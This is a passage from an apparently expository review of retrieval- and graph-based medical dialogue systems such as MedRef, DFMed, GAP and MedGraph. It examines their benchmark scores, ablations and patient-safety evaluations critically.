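Yan and colleagues found a more direct kind of error in school maths problems. In one case, the example mentioned a jar that "can hold 160 quarters". Llama 3 8B used this number in a different problem and got the answer wrong.

To find such cases, they gave the model each of 1,319 problems 45 times, with a different solved example each time. They then collected problems that it usually solved, together with the examples that had made it fail. Of 180 randomly sampled failures, 17 contained information copied from the example. The researchers also analysed which words most influenced the output, and they estimate that examples had distracted the model in about 60% of the failures, often without visible copying.

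Accuracy varied by only about 4 percentage points between the best and worst examples, but just 198 of the problems had the same outcome all 45 times. The other 85% were answered correctly with some examples and incorrectly with others. If medical chatbots behave the same way, two example selectors could have the same error rate and still misinform different patients.

In a medical conversation, the equivalent of the 160 quarters would be a dose, an allergy or a diagnosis that belongs to the example patient. The chatbot might tell a new patient to avoid penicillin because the example patient was allergic to it, or assume she has had a scan that only he had. These are inferences from the maths results, which come from a small, older model. Researchers could measure the problem directly by planting an unusual detail in each example, such as a rare allergy, and counting how often it appears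 in replies to other patients.

Yan and colleagues reduced the distraction by blocking the influence of certain words in the example while the model writes. For Llama 3 8B, this raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.9% on one set of maths problems and from 70.3% to 71.2% on another. The 70-billion-parameter version gained 0.4 points on the first set and did not improve on the second, which suggests that larger models may need less help. A simpler method would be to remove doses, test results and diagnoses from stored conversations and leave the doctor's questions in place. But Yan and colleagues warn that deleting words can spoil the meaning of an example.

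### Similar cases with and without a graph

*MED-COPILOT* (Chen, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested similar cases and a graph separately and together. The system is for clinicians and medical trainees, not patients. It stores 36,000 patient cases, half from intensive care records and half synthetic. Its graph comes from 643 clinical guidelines published by the World Health Organization and by NICE, the body that issues guidance for the health service in England. The system gives the model similar cases as evidence to reason from, not only as examples of how to write.

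The search for cases combines similarity of meaning with matches on keywords such as diagnoses, other illnesses and treatments. Unlike MedRef's comparison of first messages, this search could give extra weight to a word like "warfarin".

The table gives the percentage of exam questions that GPT-4.1 mini answered correctly.

| Evidence in the prompt | MedQA | MMLU, clinical questions |
|---|---|---|
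| None | 84.6 | 86.8 |
| Similar cases | 85.1 | 91.4 |
| Guideline graph | 87.0 | 95.2 |
| Both | 91.2 | 97.1 |

The graph helped more than the similar cases on both sets. On MedQA, the cases alone added only 0.5 points, or about six of the 1,273 questions, which could easily be chance. Adding the cases to the graph brought another 4.2 points, possibly because a similar case helps the model identify which of the retrieved guidelines applies, though Chen and colleagues did not test this. On the MMLU questions, the cases alone added 4.6 points and the graph alone added 8.4, but using both added only 10.3, so the two sources seem to have supplied some of the same help.

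Ordinary retrieval, without the system's graph or similar cases, scored 88.5% on MedQA, better than the graph alone, and 88.7% on the MMLU questions, well below the graph. All of these are exam questions with fixed answers. Chen and colleagues point out that no reference set exists for judging whether a retrieved patient is similar. Intensive care records would also be a poor source of comparisons for someone asking about a sore knee after a hike.

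## Building the prompt at each turn

The demonstration is one of four parts of MedRef's prompt, which the program rebuilds before every reply. Sun and colleagues write the prompt as

P = [I; H; K; E]

where I is the instruction, H the history, K the evidence and E the demonstration. The table shows what each part might contain in the consultation about blood in the stool, after the young woman has answered the doctor's first questions. The predictions and the triplet are invented.

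| Part | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Reply to the patient, with an explanation of the parts that follow |
| History | The messages so far, the entities in them (blood in stool, diarrhoea, pain, haemorrhoids) and what the doctor has done (asked questions) |
| Evidence | Predicted entities (haemorrhoids, anal fissure), predicted acts (ask a question, make a diagnosis) and up to 25 triplets, such as (anal fissure, has symptom, blood in stool) |
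| Demonstration | Part of a stored consultation that began with a similar complaint |

The history lists pain and haemorrhoids although the patient denied both, but it also includes her own words, so the language model can still take the denial into account. The Triplet Filter selects the triplets and the Demo Selector selects the demonstration. A separate neural network predicts the entities and acts a doctor would use next.

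### Predicting the doctor's next reply

This prediction step follows the design of DFMed, the earlier system that repeated a question about haemorrhoids. In *Medical Dialogue Generation via Dual Flow Modeling*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2023) based that design on two patterns they observed in consultations. The entities in one message are often directly linked in the graph to those in the previous messages, and doctors tend to ask questions before making a diagnosis.

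Xu and colleagues sorted what doctors do into seven "dialogue acts": asking, informing, diagnosing, prescribing, requesting a test, advising on daily precautions and chitchat. One message can contain several. On MedDG, informing made up 30% of the acts and asking 25%, while diagnosing made up only 7%. DFMed then works as follows:

1. It finds the entities in each message by looking for exact names from CMeKG, and adds their one-hop neighbours.
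2. One network tracks how the entities change from turn to turn, and another tracks the doctor's acts. Each also uses the other's results, because a doctor who is about to prescribe something will probably name a drug.
3. The program ranks the candidate entities, keeps the top ones and predicts the next acts.
4. BART, a small language model, writes the reply with these predictions as hints.

The entities a doctor will mention are hard to predict. The 20 top-ranked entities included only 56.5% of those the doctor went on to mention in the MedDG dataset and 52.2% in KaMed.

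The hints still had a clear effect on the scores. When Xu and colleagues removed the network that tracks entities, DFMed's entity-F1 on MedDG fell from 22.66 to 19.11. Removing the network that tracks acts lowered it only slightly, to 22.20, but cut BLEU-1 from 42.56 to 36.79. So the predicted entities mainly affected which topics a reply covered, and the predicted acts mainly affected its wording or length. About half of the doctors' replies contain no entity that the program can find in CMeKG, and for these the act is the most useful hint.

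MedRef's network likewise combines the conversation, the retrieved entities and the doctor's earlier acts. It then gives each candidate entity and each act a probability of appearing in the next reply:

probability of each entity = σ(W₁ · e₁ + b₁)

probability of each act = σ(W₂ · e₂ + b₂)

Here e₁ and e₂ are lists of numbers that represent the entities and the acts after the network has combined them with the conversation. The network learns the numbers W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and σ converts any result to a value between 0 and 1.

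The network learns by comparing its probabilities with the doctor's real reply. For each entity, the penalty is

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 if the doctor mentioned the entity and 0 otherwise. The doctor's first reply to the woman with blood in her stool mentioned haemorrhoids but not constipation. If the network gave each a probability of 0.8, the penalty would be 0.22 for haemorrhoids and 1.61 for constipation, although both were sensible things to ask about. Over thousands of consultations, the network learns what doctors on this website usually mention.

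### The learned refinement step

MedRef's refinement step is meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant retrieved entities on the predictions. During training, the doctor's reply is available and shows which entities mattered, but that reply doesn't exist yet when a real patient writes. MedRef is therefore trained to make two estimates of which entities matter, one with the doctor's reply and one without, and to bring them closer together. In live use, it relies on the estimate that doesn't need the reply.

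*Learning to Select Knowledge for Response Generation in Dialog Systems* (Lian, Xie and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to everyday conversation. In one example, a person says their favourite reading is *Twilight*. The program has several facts about the character it is playing, including that the character loves a certain band, and that they want to be a journalist but sell washing machines. Either of these could lead to a natural reply. Only the real reply ("I love to write!") shows that the fact about journalism was the right one.

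In MedRef, the estimate of what matters is a latent variable, z, a set of numbers that nobody observes or labels. The two estimates are normal distributions, each with a mean μ and a spread Σ:

prior: p(z | c, G) = N(μₚ, Σₚ)

posterior: q(z | c, G, x) = N(μ_q, Σ_q)

The prior depends on the conversation c and the retrieved entities G. The posterior also depends on x, the entities in the doctor's real reply. The training penalises the distance between them, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If z were a single number and both distributions had a standard deviation of 1, this would be

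KL(q ‖ p) = (μ_q − μₚ)² ÷ 2

If the posterior's mean were 2 and the prior's were 0, the penalty would be 2. If training then moved the prior's mean to 1.5, the penalty would fall to 0.125. The program converts z into a correction and adds it to the original representation of the entities:

refined representation = decoder(z) + original representation

The researchers train all of this together, with the total penalty

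total loss = entity loss + 0.05 × act loss + 0.05 × KL

This refinement step adjusts the numbers that represent the entities without deleting any entities, although Sun and colleagues describe it as filtering out irrelevant knowledge. The triplets in the prompt come from the original retrieved graph, so the refinement can affect the reply only through the predicted entities and acts.

The training also defines relevance by what the doctor mentioned. If a doctor recommended ibuprofen without asking about blood thinners, the posterior for that turn would mark warfarin as irrelevant. If many doctors skipped the question, MedRef would learn to skip it too.

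After training the prediction network, Sun and colleagues froze its weights and fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B, a general-purpose language model with about 6 billion parameters. Fine-tuning here meant training the model further on prompts paired with the doctors' real replies. They used LoRA, a method that needs less computation because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

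### MedDG and KaMed

Both collections of consultations come from Doctor Chunyu, a Chinese website where patients write to doctors. *MedDG* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) uses 17,864 consultations from the site's gastroenterology department, leaving out any with images or sound. Two annotators independently labelled the entities in each of 1,000 consultations, a third settled disagreements, and these consultations became the test set. A program labelled the rest, with about 97% accuracy in a check of 2,000 messages. Symptoms account for 55% of the entities mentioned, so entity-F1 on MedDG depends heavily on whether a chatbot names the same symptoms as the doctor. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark for clinical text, includes MedDG as a task in which the model writes the doctor's next response.

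Li, Ren and colleagues collected the KaMed dataset, with more than 60,000 consultations and 5,682 entities, for *Semi-Supervised Variational Reasoning for Medical Dialogue Generation* (2021). Unlike MedDG, KaMed has no entity labels, and Sun and colleagues do not explain how they found the entities when they scored replies on it. If they searched for exact names from CMeKG, as Xu and colleagues did for DFMed, the score would miss any entity that a doctor or chatbot worded differently.

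Many patients on the website send photos or voice messages, which KaMed replaces with a note that they are unavailable. Xu and colleagues removed consultations with these notes because the rest of the conversation often made little sense without the missing photos or messages. This left about 51% of the collection, and Sun and colleagues used the same subset. The subset probably contains too few complaints that doctors judge by eye, such as rashes.

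### The main scores

The table gives the scores that Sun and colleagues report for MedRef and six of the systems they compared it with. HuatuoGPT-II is a Chinese medical language model. MedRef uses ChatGLM3-6B to write its replies. The scores listed under "ChatGLM3-6B" are for that model fine-tuned on the same consultations but given only the conversation.

| System | MedDG BLEU-1 | MedDG ROUGE-1 | MedDG entity-F1 | KaMed BLEU-1 | KaMed ROUGE-1 | KaMed entity-F1 |
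|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedRef | 43.51 | 30.07 | 22.70 | 40.47 | 28.14 | 21.96 |
| DFMed | 41.74 | 28.90 | 21.54 | 39.59 | 27.67 | 21.33 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 33.16 | 29.27 | 17.43 | 32.03 | 28.02 | 20.56 |
| BART | 34.94 | 29.03 | 16.66 | 33.62 | 27.91 | 19.20 |
| GPT-2 | 35.27 | 28.74 | 16.14 | 33.76 | 26.80 | 17.26 |
| GPT-4o | 42.19 | 13.99 | 13.15 | 41.88 | 13.94 | 13.86 |
| HuatuoGPT-II | 39.03 | 10.94 | 8.67 | 40.35 | 13.84 | 12.00 |

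MedRef has the highest entity-F1 on both collections. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, also scores about 3 points higher than GPT-4o on each, although it doesn't have more medical knowledge. Unlike GPT-4o, GPT-2 had been trained on consultations from this website, so it was better at raising the topics that these doctors raise.

The same advantage explains much of MedRef's lead over GPT-4o. On KaMed, MedRef leads by 8.10 points, and the fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B leads by 6.70 without any triplets, predictions or demonstrations. On MedDG, the leads are 9.55 and 4.28 points. Sun and colleagues also attribute MedRef's lead to fine-tuning. They write that MedRef beats GPT-4o by 11.05 points of entity-F1 on MedDG, but their table gives 22.70 − 13.15 = 9.55. They probably copied 11.05 from the wrong column, since it is the difference in ROUGE-2, another word-overlap score (14.52 − 3.47).

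The comparison with DFMed is closer than the table suggests. Sun and colleagues' scores for GPT-2 and BART on MedDG match those Xu and colleagues published two years earlier, but their scores for DFMed are lower. Xu and colleagues reported an entity-F1 of 22.66 for DFMed on MedDG, only 0.04 below MedRef. On KaMed, they reported a ROUGE-1 of 28.28, slightly above MedRef's 28.14. Sun and colleagues may have run DFMed again, which would be a fair comparison, but they do not explain the difference, which on MedDG is nearly as large as the improvement they report.

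### Which parts of the prompt help

An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes. The table shows the entity-F1 for each version of MedRef.

| Version | MedDG | KaMed |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 17.43 | 20.56 |
| Conversation and predictions | 21.30 | 20.81 |
| Full system without triplets | 21.58 | 20.55 |
| Full system without demonstration | 21.84 | 20.09 |
| Full system without refinement | 21.94 | 21.51 |
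| Full system | 22.70 | 21.96 |

On MedDG, the full system scores 5.27 points higher than using the conversation alone. Predictions of which entities and acts to expect in the doctor's reply, given to the language model, account for 3.87 of those points (73%). The triplets, demonstration and refinement together add the other 1.40.

On KaMed, the full system gains only 1.40 points, and the predictions contribute just 0.25 of that. KaMed covers many more diseases and entities than MedDG, so the predictions may be less accurate there. DFMed's predictions were also worse on KaMed.

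The other parts account for the remaining 1.15 points on KaMed, but only in combination. The version with predictions, refinement and triplets but no demonstration scored 20.09, and the version without triplets scored 20.55. Both scored lower than the predictions alone. Only the two versions with both triplets and a demonstration did better. Perhaps a model needs an example to make good use of the facts. Chance could also play a part, because Sun and colleagues report no repeated training runs and the difference between 20.55 and 20.81 is small.

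Adding triplets to an otherwise complete prompt raised entity-F1 by 1.12 points on MedDG and 1.41 on KaMed. This probably understates the graph's contribution, because the prediction network also takes candidate entities from the graph, so the version without triplets still uses it indirectly. The only version that clearly doesn't use the graph is the one with the conversation alone, but it also lacks every other component, so comparing against it can't isolate the graph's effect.

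The refinement is the most mathematically elaborate part of MedRef, but it seems to matter least. Across six scores and two collections, removing it had the smallest effect of the three parts in 11 of 12 comparisons and never had the largest, although Sun and colleagues write that removing it causes the largest drop "across all evaluation metrics". On MedDG, entity-F1 fell by 0.76 without the refinement, 0.86 without the demonstration and 1.12 without the triplets. On KaMed, the drops were 0.45, 1.87 and 1.41, respectively.

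The predictions also raised BLEU-1 on MedDG from 33.16 to 41.63 but lowered ROUGE-1 from 29.27 to 28.68, with the same pattern on KaMed. Longer replies would explain this, because BLEU penalizes replies shorter than the reference, while entity-F1 does not measure length. In the consultation about blood in the stool, a system that Sun and colleagues call "Baseline", probably the fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B, asked only how long the problem had lasted.

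### Ratings by medical students

The medical students who rated replies from 1 to 5 gave these average scores:

| Replies from | Fluency | Knowledge accuracy | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real doctors | 3.70 | 3.75 | 3.95 |
| MedRef | 3.55 | 3.68 | 3.79 |
| DFMed | 3.42 | 3.57 | 3.65 |
| MedRef, conversation and predictions only | 2.91 | 3.05 | 3.14 |

MedRef scored 0.11 higher than DFMed on knowledge accuracy and 0.07 lower than the real doctors. Sun and colleagues don't report how many replies the students rated, how many students took part or how well they agreed. If the students rated 100 replies from each system, and scores typically varied by about a point from one reply to the next, a difference of 0.11 could easily be due to chance. Earlier studies of such systems report these details. Li, Ren and colleagues had three annotators from a hospital rate replies in 600 consultations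 without knowing which system wrote them. Xu and colleagues used 100 cases and three annotators, whose agreement was moderate (kappa 0.53).

In the earlier ratings by Xu and colleagues, DFMed scored 2.14 for knowledge accuracy on MedDG, against 3.97 for real doctors. In Sun and colleagues' study, it scored 3.57 against 3.75. The gap shrank from 1.83 points to 0.18, although the later study did not set out to improve DFMed. Sun and colleagues define knowledge accuracy as the correctness of the medical terms, and a reply can use every term correctly and still give bad advice. A small gap between MedRef and real doctors on this scale is therefore weak evidence that MedRef's medical content is nearly as accurate as theirs.

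The last row of the table gives the best support for the triplets, the demonstration and the refinement. Without them, knowledge accuracy fell by 0.63. But fluency fell by 0.64 and overall quality by 0.65, so the students may have given lower marks for everything when a reply read badly. A demonstration could make replies read better without making them more accurate. Entity-F1 may be a poor measure of accuracy. The version without all three had an entity-F1 of 21.30 on MedDG, almost the same as the 21.54 reported for DFMed, but the students rated its knowledge accuracy half a point lower.

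### Resemblance without a count of hallucinations

These results show that MedRef's replies resemble those of doctors on one website more closely than most other systems' replies do, and perhaps slightly more closely than DFMed's. Sun and colleagues never count hallucinations, so the results do not show that MedRef makes fewer false statements. *Faithful Medical Dialogue Generation Using Homo-Heterogeneous Exemplar-based In-Context Knowledge Grounding* (Priya, Goyal and Ekbal, 2026) reports that its system, which also retrieves material using the conversation and medical knowledge, reduced hallucinations on two other collections of medical conversations.

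Wu and colleagues tested MedKP on MedDG and KaMed, measuring entity-F1 and hallucination. The hallucination score covers only what a reply says about the patient, and lower is better. They counted only replies in which the doctor mentioned at least one entity, so their entity-F1 scores are not comparable with those for MedRef.

| System | MedDG entity-F1 | MedDG hallucination | KaMed entity-F1 | KaMed hallucination |
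|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 17.27 | 1.05 | 14.67 | 0.80 |
| BART | 17.89 | 1.05 | 16.20 | 0.71 |
| DFMed | 24.76 | 1.06 | 25.75 | 0.69 |
| MedKP | 31.41 | 1.03 | 31.71 | 0.20 |

DFMed scores far above BART on entity-F1 in both collections, but almost the same on hallucination. On MedDG, MedKP's entity-F1 was also much higher, yet its hallucination score hardly changed. Adding entity and act labels to a version of MedKP that already had facts from the graph raised entity-F1 from 27.73 to 31.41, while hallucination went from 0.97 to 1.03. On KaMed, MedKP did much better on both scores, so the two can improve together, but a gain in one is poor evidence of a gain in the other.

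Experts can rate a reply highly even when its wording is less like the doctor's. Liu and colleagues tested a simple method that predicts the next entities, then copies a sentence mentioning them from a real doctor in another consultation. It had the lowest BLEU-1 of all their systems (23.08), but annotators with consultation experience gave it 4.29 out of 5 for medical expertise, compared with 3.55 for the best system that wrote its own replies. The copied sentences were medically sound because doctors had written them, but they did not match the wording of the doctor in the consultation being tested.

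When the young woman with blood in her stool asked which hospital department to register with, the doctor told her to go directly to emergency surgery or to proctology. MedRef answered "Proctology department". Sun and colleagues credit this answer largely to retrieved knowledge, but "Baseline" gave the same one. Both left out emergency surgery, which could matter to someone who is bleeding. Entity-F1 cannot detect this omission because MedDG's labels do not include hospital departments.

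## Keeping track of the individual patient

Losartan treats high blood pressure but can seriously harm a fetus, so the first fact alone leads to bad advice for a pregnant woman. Doctors often give labetalol for high blood pressure in pregnancy, but it can narrow the airways, which is a risk for some people with lung disease. The right advice can also depend on the patient's current drugs, such as warfarin when the question is about ibuprofen, and on symptoms the patient has denied.

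A general medical graph can store the rule (losartan, contraindicated in, pregnancy), but not the fact that a particular patient is pregnant. Most chatbots rely on the language model to identify such facts in the conversation. Some research systems also record them in a second graph, called a patient graph, which describes one person.

### How a patient graph works

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GAP*, describe a system that recommends drugs during an online consultation. It builds the patient graph as follows:

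1. A language model picks out the diseases, symptoms and drugs in each of the patient's messages.
2. The model reads the surrounding messages and records the status of each one. For a disease or symptom, this is whether the patient or doctor has said it is present or absent, and whether it is part of the patient's history. For a drug, it is whether the patient has taken it, whether it worked and whether the doctor recommended it.
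3. The program links these entities to a node for the patient, along with the patient's age, sex, blood pressure and pregnancy status if anyone has mentioned them. Other people in the conversation can have their own nodes.
4. The program matches the names to those in a general medical graph, which connects the patient to general facts.

Suppose the woman with the sore knee adds, "I've never had asthma. Paracetamol didn't help. My mother has gout." Her graph might then contain these entries:

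| Entity | Person | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | Patient | Taken |
| Knee pain | Patient | Present |
| Asthma | Patient | Absent |
| Paracetamol | Patient | Taken, did not work |
| Gout | Mother | Present |

A plain list of entities, like the one in MedRef's prompt, would lose these distinctions.

*MedKGI* (2025) uses a simpler record with separate lists of symptoms the patient has affirmed and denied. The language model is instructed to change only what the latest message confirms and to keep everything else unless the patient contradicts it. An early mistake can therefore stay in the record for the rest of the conversation. GAP reduces this risk by giving the language model the conversation as well as the record.

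### GAP and the pregnant patient

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has high blood pressure and bronchitis. One chatbot overlooks the pregnancy and recommends losartan. Another recommends labetalol without considering the bronchitis.

GAP would have "pregnant" in the patient graph and could find pregnancy among losartan's contraindications in the general graph. It would then add a sentence to the prompt to rule out the drug. To find such matches, it uses patterns that medical professionals defined in advance to link a patient's conditions to possible treatments. It also turns the matches into questions for a language model and a web search, because a graph may have no entry for a combination such as high blood pressure, pregnancy and bronchitis. Separately, it adds as many as three general facts of the type the next reply seems to need,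 such as treatments for a symptom.

The researchers tested GAP on DialMed, a set of real consultations about respiratory, digestive and skin problems. The systems based on language models chose from a list of drugs, and the researchers compared their choices with the doctor's. F1 works like entity-F1 but counts only drugs. The Jaccard score is the number of drugs that both the system and the doctor chose, divided by the number that either chose.

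| Method | Jaccard | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, direct question | 14.49 | 19.65 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with examples | 28.55 | 36.19 |
| Patient graph only | 26.71 | 36.24 |
| General triplets about mentioned entities | 30.15 | 42.44 |
| GAP without neighbouring facts | 32.03 | 43.89 |
| GAP without patterns | 33.66 | 48.90 |
| GAP | 39.28 | 54.27 |
| DDN, trained on this task | 42.62 | 59.77 |

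The patient graph alone scored only 0.05 F1 points higher than step-by-step reasoning with examples, and its Jaccard score was lower, although Zhong and colleagues write that it beats language models without outside knowledge. The large gains came from adding general knowledge. The researchers did not test GAP with general knowledge but without the patient graph, so it's unclear how much those gains depend on knowing the patient's status.

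The scores also don't measure safety. If the doctor prescribed one antihistamine and GAP recommended an equally good one, GAP would get no credit, just as if it had recommended a drug that could harm the patient. Three experts examined 30 poor recommendations from step-by-step prompting and found that most didn't account for something in the conversation, but Zhong and colleagues report no such analysis for GAP.

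One of their examples of an overlooked factor is pregnancy when choosing loratadine for itching. Their source advises caution, but doctors in many countries recommend loratadine to pregnant patients. A graph that stores "use with caution" and "never use" as the same relation could rule out a suitable drug.

### TriMediQ and GraphMed-LT

Meng, Meng and colleagues (2025) introduced TriMediQ in *Triplet-Structured Knowledge Integration for Multi-Turn Medical Reasoning* and later developed it into GraphMed-LT. Both systems answer multiple-choice questions through a simulated consultation. A "doctor" model sees the question and a brief description of the patient, and can ask for more information over up to ten turns. A "patient" model answers only with facts from the full record. After each answer, another model writes up to three triplets, such as (patient, has symptom, fatigue), and adds them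 to a graph of the patient's information. A small neural network converts the graph into numbers that go directly into the doctor model's input.

TriMediQ's graph contains only what the patient has said. GraphMed-LT also retrieves three triplets from PrimeKG at each turn and labels every edge as "patient" or "retrieved". If a patient reports fatigue and it retrieves (anaemia, has symptom, fatigue), the label marks anaemia as background knowledge rather than something the patient reported. GraphMed-LT also trains the doctor model, which TriMediQ leaves unchanged, and has the model process the evidence five more times before answering.

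The main test, iMedQA, consists of 1,273 consultations adapted from MedQA exam questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with Qwen-2.5-72B as the doctor model. MEDIQ, the system that TriMediQ extends, works from the text of the conversation. ProMed, which trains a model to ask informative questions, scored highest of the seven systems compared with GraphMed-LT. The five not in the table scored between 55.0% and 65.2%.

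| System | iMedQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| MEDIQ | 61.5 |
| TriMediQ, triplets as text in the prompt | 64.6 |
| ProMed | 67.5 |
| TriMediQ | 71.4 |
| GraphMed-LT | 73.0 |

Writing the patient's facts as triplets in the prompt added 3.1 points to MEDIQ's score. The other 6.8 points of TriMediQ's lead required training on about 10,000 similar questions, so some of that gain may come from familiarity with that type of question. On iCRAFT-MD, a set of 140 skin cases with no training questions of its own, TriMediQ led MEDIQ by 5.7 points, or about eight cases.

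In Meng and colleagues' results for iCRAFT-MD, TriMediQ's lead shrank from 9.1 points at turn 2 (52.2% against 43.1%) to 7.6 points at turn 10 (58.2% against 50.6%). This contradicts their claim that TriMediQ's advantage grows as a consultation gets longer.

The general facts in GraphMed-LT seem to matter much less than the facts about the patient. Removing all the retrieved triplets lowered accuracy on iMedQA by 0.7 points. Adding irrelevant retrieved triplets at a rate of 20% lowered it by 1.9 points, and corrupting relations at the same rate lowered it by 4.5 points. The researchers credit the edge labels with limiting the harm from irrelevant triplets, but did not test a version without the labels.

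In a manual check of 100 cases, the patient's answers supported 98% of the triplets extracted from them. This check cannot reveal facts that the model failed to extract. The extraction instructions suggest relations for symptoms, drugs, allergies and family history, but none for a denial. In the researchers' example, the question is which drug to give a woman with insomnia and low mood. She denies suicidal thoughts and takes no medication, and neither fact fits any of the suggested relations. Meng and colleagues advise against using GraphMed-LT with patients.

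### Facts that change over time

GAP's record of whether a patient has taken a drug doesn't distinguish between drugs she still takes and drugs she has stopped. If the woman with the sore knee stopped warfarin a year ago, "taken: yes" would still be correct.

In *MedGraph*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a patient graph for assistants that talk to the same person over many sessions. It links each fact to a person and a date. When a drug's dose changes or the patient stops taking it, the program adds a new record and keeps the old one, so it can distinguish what the patient takes now from what they took before.

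Before each answer, the program searches the recorded facts about the patient for relevant ones. It also adds every recorded allergy, contraindication, drug interaction and history of surgery or bleeding, whether or not it seems relevant. A filter like MedRef's therefore cannot remove a recorded warning about the patient. But the program never deletes these facts, so it would keep including a suspected penicillin allergy even after a test had ruled it out.

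Zhang and colleagues based this design on 150 wrong answers from five other memory systems. In 108 cases, the evidence given to the language model included health facts about someone else. In 24, the evidence was out of date or did not make the current state clear, and in 18 it lacked a safety fact that the answer needed. One system left out a recorded allergy to co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic, when the patient asked about antibiotics. These counts do not prove that the flaws in the evidence caused the wrong answers.

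The researchers then tested MedGraph on 967 questions about long patient histories. About two thirds of the sessions in these histories concerned other people or general health. With GPT-5.1 writing the answers, MedGraph averaged 51.9%, compared with 41.4% for text retrieval, the best of the five other systems. On questions that required inferences from the patient's conditions and drugs, MedGraph scored 37.9% and text retrieval 22.2%. MedGraph got most of these questions wrong, though a newer model might do better.

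Much of the gain came from extracting the facts. A simple keyword search scored 33.0% when run on the original conversations and 43.6% when run on MedGraph's short, dated facts about named people.

### The conversation about blood in the stool

Sun and colleagues rely on the consultation about blood in the stool to show that MedRef keeps track of the patient. DFMed asked about haemorrhoids and pain just after the young woman had denied both, whereas they write that MedRef "remains consistent with the patient's current health information".

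But MedRef made a similar mistake. The woman said in her first message that her stool was not particularly hard. MedRef's first reply included a question about hard stools, and its second included "Is your stool dry?" A doctor might reasonably check again, since "not particularly hard" is vague, but the same defence applies to DFMed's question about haemorrhoids.

The example also can't show that the graph or the demonstration kept MedRef consistent. The "Baseline" system, which probably had neither, asked whether she had eaten spicy food, and the question did not conflict with anything she had said.

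One chosen conversation can show that an error is possible, but not how often each system makes it. To measure this, researchers could take every turn in MedDG's 999 test consultations that follows a patient's denial of a symptom. Clinicians who did not know which system wrote each reply could then count the replies that asked about the symptom again or assumed the patient had it. Repeating the test once without the triplets and once without the demonstration would show whether either one helps.

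### Measuring fit to the patient

The rest of the evidence for Sun and colleagues' claim that MedRef's replies are patient-specific comes from overlap with doctors' replies and from ratings that did not include fit to the patient. GAP's drug scores measure agreement with a prescription, and GraphMed-LT's scores measure exam answers. Other studies test more directly whether replies fit the patient.

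**Contradictions.** Wu and colleagues' hallucination score for MedKP includes contradictions of what the patient said. *MedMT-Bench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models remember what the user said in 400 conversations averaging 22 rounds. Some discuss several people and end with a question such as "How should he be treated?" In others the user's statements conflict. For example, a patient reports having diarrhoea seven or eight times, then in a later message says three or four times a day, and the model should ask which is right. Human reviewers passed GPT-5, the best model overall, on 63% of the memory cases and 50% of those that called for clarification. The researchers kept cases that several models had failed, so these figures do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

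A patient graph can also provide the facts for such a test. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) builds one from hospital records and uses it to simulate patients, so evaluators know each patient's history, allergies and drugs.

**Missed contraindications.** *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 2,443 simulated consultations, each containing a contraindication or a drug interaction. The model chooses among an unrelated drug, a drug that treats the complaint but is unsafe for this patient, and a suitable drug. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, chose correctly in 59% of the contraindication cases and 38% of the interaction cases. The eight models averaged 28% on interactions, below the 33% expected from guessing, probably because the unsafe drug matched the complaint so well.

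These models are now old, and the answer key depends on a drug database. Zhao and colleagues treated a drug as safe if the database did not list the risk in question, so a gap in the database could make the key wrong. Even so, this would be a more relevant test of GAP than agreement with a doctor's prescription.

**Requests for missing context.** In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians assessed 888 replies from four chatbots. One of the problems they labelled was failing to ask a critical question, such as whether a patient with "period bleeding" had already gone through menopause. They judged 21.6% of Claude's replies and 43.2% of Llama's to be problematic, but these figures also count replies with false content, missing advice or poor writing. Almost all the replies date from late 2024, and only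 one physician judged each.

Zhong and colleagues tested GAP's questions on simulated patients. Language models judged whether each system asked about essentials such as allergies and whether it obtained the key facts. The combined score was 0.63 for GAP, 0.51 for GPT-3.5 and 0.78 for human experts. The recall score that Sun, Yu and colleagues used for KG-Followup also counts useful questions. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) would also give a low mark to a model that asks an essential question too late to affect the decision. Simply telling a model to ask more questions may not help. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites earlier work in which this made models perform worse.

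*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied 15,555 real health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It adapted a method from *Safe for Whom?* (2025), which used constructed user profiles. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the safety of each conversation twice, once without background on the user and once with a profile drawn from the user's earlier conversations.

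Without the profile, the judge rated between 20.6% and 26.3% of conversations in each country as high-risk. With the profile, that share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations that had seemed safe were rated unsafe for that user. Fitness advice went from one of the seemingly safest categories to one of the riskiest, because exercise or fasting that suits most adults can harm someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder.

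This is the closest of these studies to ordinary use, but the judge was a language model, not a clinician. Seeing a list of someone's illnesses may also make the judge more likely to rate any answer as high-risk. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could test for this by giving the judge another user's profile. If the high-risk share rose nearly as much, most of the increase would come from this bias in the judge rather than from advice that was wrong for the person who asked.

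## Graph retrieval compared with text retrieval on patient questions

A fair test of graph retrieval against text retrieval would change only the retrieval method and keep the language model, questions and medical material the same. Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*. They built three versions of a chatbot for people recovering from surgery at the Mayo Clinic, and clinicians marked every answer.

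### The three versions

All three versions searched the same instructions for patients recovering from plastic and reconstructive surgery, on topics such as wound care, lifting, medication and signs of complications. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers in each version, with the same rules for handling emergencies and irrelevant questions.

The text-only version divided the instructions into passages of up to 1,400 characters and gave the model the eight passages closest in meaning to the question.

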